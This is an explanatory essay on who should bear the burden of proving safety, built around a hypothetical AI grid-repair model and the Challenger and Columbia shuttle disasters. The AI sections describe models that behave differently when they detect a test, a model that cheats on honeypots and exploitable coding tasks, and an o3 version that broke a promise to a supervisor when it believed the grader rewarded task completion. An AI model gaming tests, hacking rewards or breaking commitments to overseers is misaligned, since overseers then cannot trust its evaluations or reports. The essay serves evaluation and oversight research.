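# Who must prove safety when an AI developer and its overseer disagree

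## What does it mean to carry the burden of proving safety?

In law and in engineering, the burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim. The side that carries it loses if the claim is not established. The outcome of a dispute over the safety of a complex machine often depends on who carries this burden. In such a dispute, a developer claims that its system is safe enough to use, and an overseer has the duty or the authority to check that claim. Who carries the burden hardly matters when the evidence is strong, because the two usually agree, but it can decide the outcome by itself when the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

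In a hypothetical case, a company has trained an AI model to find and repair faults in the software that runs electricity networks. Before release, the company tests the model in 400 scenarios. Each gives it an opportunity to do something forbidden, such as switching off a monitoring program that slows the repair down, and in all 400 it leaves the monitoring alone. But when the overseer's staff read the transcripts, they find many in which the model's written reasoning mentions that the network looks simulated. They suspect that it would switch the monitoring off on a live network. They can't prove this and the company can't rule it out, because neither can safely test the model on a live network.

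The overseer suspects the model is dangerous but hasn't shown it, and the company has 400 clean results that don't bear on the point in dispute. Given this evidence, the company releases the model if the rule is "release unless shown dangerous" and keeps it in the laboratory if the rule is "hold unless shown safe". The outcome would depend on the rule even if both sides agreed that the chance of a hidden danger was one in ten.

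The overseer's suspicion is plausible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to the press release AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* draws on the same report to make the broader point that test results often fail to predict real-world performance, either because models produce inflated scores or because the test environment differs too much from the real one.

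Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a close real counterpart. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on a set of honeypots, which are test environments that contain a deliberate temptation to cheat. The model almost never cheated in nearly all of them. In one where it did, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task that had exploitable flaws but no planted bait. peralice describes these findings as very tentative and based on a couple of days' work.

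Anthropic's own figures raise the same worry but don't settle it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's published assessment of the related model Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The assessment gives little or no estimate of in which direction those choices shifted, or by how much, which an overseer would most want to know.

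It is also not obvious whether models do better or worse in tests than in actual use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from actual use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate a lot, whether or not the stated purpose was correct. The line that peralice added named what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible. An overseer who knows that tests can mislead therefore has good reason to doubt a clean result, but has not yet shown that the model is dangerous.

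### Producing evidence and persuading

Black's Law Dictionary, which the New York Courts quote in *What is burden of proof?*, treats the burden of proof as a rule about which party loses when there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too hard to find. The burden has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence that a reasonable decision-maker could find in your favour. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

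Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, sought disability benefits for black lung disease, and the judge who first heard his claim found the two sides' evidence equally convincing. Ondecko won because the Department of Labor had a "true doubt" rule that gave ties to the claimant. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), which included his claim, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule. It held that federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award, so the same evenly balanced evidence now meant that the claimant lost.

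The opinion also draws on an 1833 Massachusetts case for a distinction that is important in safety reviews. The burden of persuasion stays with the party that started with it, but the duty to produce evidence can shift to the other side once one side has made a case strong enough to win if unanswered.

In the invented case, the company has met its burden of production, because its 400 clean results would be enough if nobody objected to them. It is then fair to ask the overseer for more than a bad feeling, and the remarks in the transcripts are more than that. But asking for a reason to doubt is much less demanding than asking for proof of danger. People in a review meeting can move from "tell us why you're worried" to "prove that it will fail" without anyone announcing a change of rule. This reverses the burden, because the overseer must now show that the system is unsafe, when before the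 company had to show that it was safe.

Many proposals for AI regulation try to put the burden of proving safety on the developer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies their shared reason, which is that developers know more about their models than regulators do.

### Standard, default and authority

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. People often treat the two as the same thing, and the legal dictionary entry that FindLaw reproduces under *Burden Of Proof* notes that "burden of proof" sometimes simply means the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) shows the difference. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the distributor had to show that they fell under an exemption for outside salesmen. The dispute was over how strong its evidence had to be. The trial court had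 required "clear and convincing" evidence, and the distributor lost. The justices ruled unanimously that the ordinary civil standard applied, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the evidence under that standard.

The employees had argued for the tougher standard partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court rejected that argument, noting that employers also control much of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. So, at least in American employment law, better access to the evidence does not by itself mean a party must meet a tougher standard.

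A strict burden of proof can have no effect if the standard for meeting it is lax. Suppose the electricity model falls under "hold unless shown safe", but the regulations count a full pass on the 400 scenarios as showing it. The company carries the burden but still gets to release the model, even though the overseer's doubt hasn't been addressed. The two rules produce different outcomes only when the standard is demanding enough to leave the disputed point open.

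The default outcome is what happens if neither side establishes its claim. It normally goes against the side that carries the burden, but procedural rules can change that. For example, if an overseer has thirty days to object and silence then counts as approval, a developer who formally has to prove safety can win by waiting. A "hold" on release may also prevent less than it seems to. If the company's own engineers already use the model every day, keeping it from customers doesn't remove the exposure from that internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson made the related point in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

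Someone must also have the authority to decide whether a system is safe enough, and this need not be the person who checked the evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under the AI industry's current safety frameworks the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. If that is right, a developer can nominally carry the burden of proving safety while also deciding whether it has met that burden.

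Someone with authority over the decision may choose to go ahead despite a known, unresolved risk, which engineers call risk acceptance. This can be reasonable, but it differs from finding that the developer has proved its claim. If the record doesn't distinguish the two, it is hard to tell later what anyone believed.

### Why "not shown to be unsafe" is weaker than "shown to be safe"

A review can show that a system is safe, that it is unsafe, or neither. "Not shown to be unsafe" describes both the systems shown to be safe and the undecided ones, including those nobody has examined. People who treat the phrase as a finding of safety count every undecided system as safe.

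Still, a search that finds nothing can be real evidence of safety. How much it is worth depends on how likely the search was to find the danger had the danger been there. Put numbers on the invented case. Before the tests, the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model would disable monitoring on a live network. A harmless model would certainly pass all 400 scenarios. If a dangerous one would pass them only 5% of the time, then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new chance of danger of

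(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

That result is very reassuring. Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the scenarios as tests and pass 90% of the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.90 leaves about a 9.1% chance that the model is dangerous, so the overseer has learned almost nothing. Another 4,000 scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. (Even without this flaw, a run of passes supports only a limited claim about rare failures.) The company and the overseer can therefore accept the same test results but still disagree about how likely a dangerous model would have been to pass.

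A developer can sometimes get evidence of safety from a test on which safe and dangerous systems would behave differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tried to build such a test, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 described in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). They wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever its automated grader rewards. The two behave identically in ordinary training, because the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers trained copies of the same model on made-up documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded, then had each copy promise a supervisor not to edit a file that its task required it to edit. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader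 rewarded honesty. A model that acted only on its promise would not have shown this gap. A small gap would have been some evidence of safety, which good behaviour in ordinary training could not provide.

Engineers prove a system safe by providing sufficient evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use under stated conditions, which is a weaker standard than mathematical proof. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a target for an AI model that allows some risk, but less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. They also write that a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe until convincing arguments support the opposite, which is "hold unless shown safe" with a standard short of certainty.

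Requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban if proof meant certainty, because nobody could provide it. Requiring sufficient evidence need not be a ban, but the complaint that it is one is partly right when no one knows how to produce that evidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is not yet a reliable way to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Until someone finds one, a serious standard would in practice keep those systems on hold, and whoever sets the standard should say so.

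### Who oversees, and who doubts

Overseers differ in what they can do when they doubt a developer's safety claim. A regulator may have the legal power to forbid a release, but it depends heavily on what the developer discloses. A customer agency, such as NASA when it buys astronaut flights from a private company, can refuse to use the product and can write its demands for evidence into the contract. But it also wants the product, often by a certain date, which gives it a reason to accept the developer's evidence. Outside evaluators test systems and may publish what they find, but they often have no power to stop a release. An internal safety board has the closest access to the evidence, but its members work for the organisation whose claim they are checking.

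Either the developer or the overseer may doubt that a model is safe. According to Novara Media, at least 24 sources told Axios in November 2026 that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot control their most advanced models, and some of them added that executives are out of touch with the size of the risk. These anonymous opinions don't establish that any particular model is unsafe, but they do show that a company's official claim can hide serious disagreement among the people who built the system.

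In a reversed version of the invented case, the overseer is content with 400 passes and wants the model in service before winter, but two of the company's own engineers have noticed the remarks about a simulated network. If the working rule is "hold unless shown safe", the engineers need only point to the gap in the evidence. If it is "release unless shown dangerous", they have to demonstrate a failure that nobody has seen to their own managers and an impatient customer, and they would probably suffer some consequences for it. A rule written only for the relationship between company and overseer may not help them.

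Spaceflight is a useful source of evidence about such disputes because engineers and managers wrote down their arguments at the time or testified about them afterwards, and the outcomes of the flights are known. Those outcomes should be interpreted carefully, since a badly reasoned launch can still end in a safe landing.

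## What happened when engineers were asked to prove Challenger unsafe?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged their case, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it. NASA, as both overseer and customer, wanted to use a product that its own developer doubted.

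### How the joints sealed and why cold mattered

Thiokol shipped each motor to Florida in segments, which workers stacked and joined near the launch site. At each of these "field joints", six in all, a steel tongue on one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in.

When the motor ignited, the rising pressure had to push the primary O-ring across its groove and squeeze it into the gap between the metal parts. The same pressure bent those parts apart, so the ring had to seal before the gap grew too wide. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he was comfortable with the seal during the first 170 milliseconds, but that between 170 and 330 milliseconds he no longer thought it likely to form.

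The secondary O-ring could catch gas that slipped past the primary ring early on, but once the metal parts had spread, it might no longer touch both of them. NASA had therefore reclassified the joint in 1982 as a part without a dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in Marshall's official history, nearly all the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the second ring would work most of the time.

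Cold stiffened the rubber and thickened the grease around it, which slowed the ring down. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In bench tests in June 1985, Thiokol had checked whether an O-ring kept touching the metal as the joint opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that the brick comparison was "a little dramatic", because other tests had shown that even a hardened ring would squeeze into the gap and seal.

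### The teleconference

Thiokol's engineers learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at launch time would probably be in the twenties Fahrenheit. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F. Managers from both organisations first discussed this by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for shuttle projects, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. They arranged a larger call for that evening, which began at 8:45 and linked Utah, Alabama and Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

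The engineers' main evidence was flight 51-C, launched in January 1985 with O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas had blown past primary rings in two field joints and left arcs of jet-black grease behind them. Boisjoly argued that colder rings would seal even later, perhaps too late for the secondary ring to help. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't because he had no data, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He and a colleague had been trying to get better data on cold O-rings since October.

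Someone on the line pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, the engineers' term for gas getting past a ring, and that it had launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the deposits on 51-C were much larger and blacker. Other data also seemed to weaken his argument. Thiokol had fired motors on the ground at temperatures as low as 36°F without any blow-by, and small-scale tests with cold gas at 30°F had shown no effect. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, objected that the ground firings were a poor guide. He told the Presidential Commission that technicians had crawled into those motors and repaired holes in the protective putty by hand, and that the motors had left their heated building only about six hours before firing.

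Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with O-rings below 53°F. That was the lowest temperature in the flight record, not a calculated failure point for the seal.

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that nothing in the charts changed NASA's existing reasons for flying the joint. He said NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Witnesses remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy didn't deny using some of those words but said people had taken them out of context. He said he had meant that a standing 53°F limit might ground the shuttle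 until spring.

Mulloy was arguing about a permanent rule, but the engineers were worried about the next morning's launch. For that flight alone, the wait would have been much shorter. McDonald recalled that Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, expected morning temperatures in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation. He also said he would not launch if Thiokol opposed it.

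Reinartz added that he understood the motor to be qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, which made a limit of 53°F look too strict. But the forecast was also well below 40°F. When McDonald later pressed this point, Mulloy answered that the lower limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this ridiculous, because such a huge mass would stay warm through hours of extreme cold even if the O-rings did not.

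At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private discussion lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, one of the engineers, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers, who were by then somewhat reassured by tests in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut away up to an eighth of an inch of it. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund joined the other three vice presidents in favour of launching.

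Kilminster came back on the line at about eleven and said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and the fax Kilminster sent afterwards conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. None of the participants described anyone at Marshall asking Kilminster to quantify his new position, although it rested on the same data that had been too weak to support the old one.

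The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, later that night and didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the issue resolved at his level because the launch would break no existing rule. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

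### Why nobody could supply the proof

At an ordinary flight readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its motors were ready. Boisjoly told the commission that this time "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, which he called a total reversal of the usual position. Lund, a Thiokol manager, likewise said that Marshall had always made the company defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol looked for a way to prove that the motor wouldn't work and couldn't find one. Lund said that he should have noticed the switch at the time but recognised it only several days later.

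Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, explained to Boisjoly why the search was hopeless. He asked whether Boisjoly had been trying to prove that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that five of the seals hadn't failed, so if Boisjoly had proved that cold made the seals fail, he would have been wrong about those five.

The engineers claimed that cold made failure more likely. That can be true, and reason enough to wait, even if the next launch would probably succeed. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who took part in the call, made the same point forty years later in an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. He recalled that the engineers were saying the risk had gone up significantly, but that to prove a launch unsafe "you have to show that it's going to fail".

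### Rockwell and the ice

A second contractor, Rockwell International, went through something similar the next morning. Rockwell had built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Crews had left water running slowly overnight to keep the pipes at the launch pad from freezing, and the wind and cold had turned it into large amounts of ice on the launch tower. Rockwell feared that igniting the engines would throw or suck pieces of ice into the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not consider it safe to launch.

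This message weakened as it was passed along. At the mission management team's nine o'clock meeting, Robert Glaysher of Rockwell said, by his own account, that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". His colleague Martin Cioffoletti said that they didn't have enough data to be sure that nothing would hit the orbiter. Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered Glaysher declining to give an unqualified "go" because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. Aldrich added that Glaysher "did not ask or insist that we not launch".

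Aldrich did have some evidence of safety. NASA engineers in Florida and Houston had calculated that falling ice would not reach the orbiter in the current wind or a somewhat stronger one, and Glaysher did not dispute their analysis. But nobody yet knew how ice already on the platform would move when the boosters ignited.

Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said afterwards that Rockwell's words hadn't sounded like its usual "no-go". John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, agreed that he had never used that phrase. He had told NASA that Rockwell could not prove the launch was safe, and added that "normally that's what we were asked to do".

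If a contractor has to show that a launch is safe, "we cannot assure that it is safe" is already a refusal, and the launch stops unless someone else supplies the missing assurance. Aldrich and his colleagues heard it as a reservation, which left them free to go ahead. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and did not conclude that NASA had overridden a no-launch recommendation. It still criticised NASA for apparently "requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch". The commission wrote this about the ice, which did not cause the accident. Its formal finding about Thiokol was different: the company's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. (The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found a similar reversal of the burden.)

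### Was the hard questioning routine?

Marshall's managers rejected the commission's account. Mulloy testified that he always probed the basis of a contractor's conclusions and had never asked Thiokol to prove the joint would fail. Frank Adams, a Marshall engineer who took part, said he had sat through the same kind of questioning thousands of times. *The Challenger Accident* sides with them on much of this, arguing that the commission oversimplified events by dismissing what Marshall's people said, and that they had honestly concluded, after years of study, that the joint was not hazardous.

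The chapter also criticizes Thiokol's analysis. The engineers mixed data from ground firings and flights, although technicians had packed the putty differently in the two. They also pooled damage in the field joints with damage in the nozzle joints, although the two had different causes. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature, and they ended up comparing only two flights, one cold and one warm. Thiokol had also already undermined its warning. After reviewing the damage on 51-C in February 1985, it told Marshall that the joints were acceptable for flight and did not ask for a temperature limit. In August, it joined Marshall in telling NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

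In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan also treated tough questioning as normal in NASA's reviews and Thiokol's argument as weak by the standards both organisations used. Her best-known idea is the "normalization of deviance". As The Public's Radio summarises it, flights continued after engineers had identified the O-ring problem because it had not yet caused a disaster, and the damage came to seem normal.

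The original standard for the joint allowed no erosion of the O-rings. On a flight in February 1984, three primary rings eroded, two in field joints and one in a nozzle joint. Marshall's review board approved the next launch, reasoning that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. In 1985 Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage in a nozzle joint, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

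This suggests that much of the burden of proof had shifted before the teleconference began. By January 1986, the established position was that the joint was safe enough to fly, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to overturn it. Marshall's managers came close to saying this when they explained that they had needed hard data to abandon a rationale in place since the second shuttle flight. But the established position covered flights at 53°F and above, so Marshall was making a new claim when it held that the old reasons still applied at 29°F. Its managers may have sincerely thought that the new claim was Thiokol's and that they were asking for support as any reviewer would.

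Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection is the best evidence for Marshall's reading. McDonald, who opposed Marshall's position, confirmed that Hardy had said it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation, without proving anything. Kilminster also requested the private discussion himself, though McDonald remembered it as a response to a request that Thiokol reassess its data. And the Marshall managers didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected after the discussion, because none of the engineers spoke up when Reinartz asked. Russell told NPR that he still regrets his silence.

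So the formal rule still favoured caution, but the standard that Thiokol's managers thought they had to meet to use their veto had changed. Hardy's promise did little to help them, because when he made it he also told them their reasons were appalling. They also had commercial reasons to give way. Their $800 million contract was up for renewal, NASA had just invited competitors to bid for part of the work, and a delay caused by the boosters could cost the company $10 million.

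The claim that this was an ordinary review is less convincing. Hardy and Adams may well be right that the tone was ordinary, but Lund, who had dealt with Marshall for years, said he had never seen it react that way to a recommendation to wait. Even before the accident, two Marshall employees noticed something odd. William Riehl, a materials engineer, wrote in his notes, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall and MTI-Wasatch is Thiokol). Houston told his Thiokol counterpart that he was surprised to find the roles reversed.

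Thiokol's poor analysis doesn't prove Marshall right either. Asking doubters for reasons is fair, and the engineers had given several: a physical mechanism, bench tests, the soot on 51-C and a forecast far colder than any previous flight. The gaps in their analysis were a reason to doubt that 53°F was a precise limit, but they did not show that 29°F was safe.

### What the flight data could have shown

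The people on the call could have made a much better argument with data they already had. They had concentrated on the seven flights with heat damage to field-joint O-rings. Plotted by temperature, these flights form a rough U, with damage at both the cold and warm ends and no visible trend. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley explained the mistake in a 1989 paper, which Cherry's *Challenger* reprints in part for statistics students. The plot left out the flights without damage because people felt those flights carried no information about temperature.

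Those flights had all been warm. Marshall's history gives the full count: all four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. Even so, a short hand calculation would have given Boisjoly numbers to offer when someone asked for them. It would also have shown that the warm flight 61-A was one of a few exceptions among many undamaged warm flights.

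How dangerous the launch was is a harder question, because 31°F, the joint temperature forecast for launch time, was 22 degrees below anything in the data. A National Research Council panel tried to estimate it after the accident. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fitted a curve to 23 of the earlier flights. At the leak-test pressure used on recent flights, the chance p that the primary ring in a given field joint would erode at temperature t was

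p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17t)).

The estimated chance of erosion in a joint's primary ring was about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The 31°F estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 50% to 100%. Erosion alone did not mean disaster, and gas had blown past the ring in only about 29% of the cases with erosion. The chance of both happening at 31°F was therefore roughly 28% per joint. The crew's survival would then have depended on the secondary ring, which had never failed in flight, so the committee had no failures from which to calculate the chance that it would fail.

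More recent studies agree about the damage but differ on how certain anyone could have been. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates an 87% or 99% chance of at least one O-ring failure at 31°F, depending on its starting assumptions. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) revisits an older analysis that allowed for doubt about which statistical model was right and put the chance of an O-ring failure between 33% and 100%. In these studies, a "failure" can be damage of the kind that earlier shuttles had survived, so the figures are not chances of losing the crew.

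Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley took up the question Thiokol could not answer, "What would have constituted proof that it was unsafe to launch?", and said that any answer had to be a probability. Using only data from before the accident, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at no less than 13% at 31°F and no less than 2% at 60°F.

If the true risk was close to 13%, a prediction that the joint would destroy the shuttle was more likely to be wrong than right, and engineers who had to prove it would have failed even with perfect statistics. But no one could have used the same figure to show that the launch was safe. Even a 2% risk would mean losing a shuttle to this joint alone on about one launch in fifty. Waiting until Thursday would have removed most of the risk from Challenger's launch, but the joint would still have been far more dangerous than either Marshall or Thiokol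 believed.

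## Why could Columbia's engineers not get the evidence they were asked for?

Seventeen years after the Challenger teleconference, engineers at NASA and its contractors again had to prove that a shuttle was in danger. This time they knew what evidence they needed and roughly who could supply it.

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The crew worked in orbit for 16 days. During re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered the wing through the hole the foam had made and melted its structure from inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces at length the surviving e-mails, logs and transcripts, which record much of what engineers and managers wrote and said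 about the foam during the flight.

### How foam strikes became acceptable

The shuttle's original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. The heat shield only had to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly that of a paper clip dropped from waist height. Flights violated the specification from the start. After Columbia's first mission, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and over the years shuttles returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights.

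Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where struts joined the tank to the orbiter. The ramp had shed foam on six flights before Columbia's last, though NASA had noticed only four of these losses. After the first, in 1983, NASA's rules required someone to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the matter by repairing the orbiter's tiles, and their paperwork didn't mention correcting the cause.

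The fourth bipod foam loss that NASA noticed came in October 2002, when a 4 by 5 by 12 inch chunk hit one of the boosters. For the first time, managers declined to classify a known bipod loss as an "in-flight anomaly", so nobody had to resolve it before the next launch. They asked the tank project for a report instead, and let its due date slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

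At the readiness review for the flight in between, the tank project argued that the tank was safe to fly. It said that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design hadn't changed, although it had. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the foam came off on about one flight in ten.

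The safe landings were weak evidence in any case. Suppose that losing a piece of the ramp had a 30% chance of destroying the shuttle. There would still have been about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that four flights with such a loss would all land safely. The safe landings therefore did not rule out a risk that nobody would have knowingly accepted.

The review did make one correction, changing the label on foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". Under NASA's definitions, the first label meant that foam posed no threat to the crew, and the second meant that it posed a known threat NASA would tolerate. But the distinction had become unclear over the years, and managers reasoned during Columbia's flight as if the review had found foam harmless. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing that flight, had attended the review without questioning its reasoning. When she reread that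 reasoning on 21 January, she wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board concluded that she was mainly worried about the next launch, which a flawed rationale could delay.

### What the damage model predicted

Photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the day after launch, but none of the cameras had a clear view of it. One had lost track of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Boeing analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that a piece about 20 inches long had hit the wing at around 510 miles per hour. Their estimates later proved very accurate.

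To work out the damage, they used an equation called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, so the equation is only known to work for debris like that. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, and the team believed at the time that it was 640 times the volume. Engineers had validated Crater for debris up to 2 inches in diameter, but the analysis used a diameter of 6 inches.

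Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small debris, and because it did not account for the dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but nobody had tested whether Crater still overestimated damage from a piece this large, or whether the dense layer would stop one.

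Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, protected the front edge of the wing, which had no tiles. For these panels, the team used a similar equation based on 1984 tests with small pieces of ice. The equation predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the panels would survive impacts at up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels, where the foam had actually hit.

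The Boeing analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it here. He did not consult the more experienced team in California, which had handled such analyses until that month. But even an expert could not have made the equation reliable so far outside its tested range. The engineers, who had to prove Columbia unsafe, therefore could not rely on it. Nobody could have used it to prove the shuttle safe either, especially since it predicted a hole.

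### Three requests for a picture

The engineers needed to know where the foam had hit and what it had done. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' group, made the first request for pictures on 17 January. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request images from the military, and Hale agreed to look into it.

The second request came on 21 January from Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. Some of his employees were on the Debris Assessment Team, the group of NASA and contractor engineers studying the strike. White phoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration in Houston. Austin called the Defense Department but said he was only gathering information.

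That same day, the team itself asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to get images. He e-mailed his engineering managers that, without better pictures, the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

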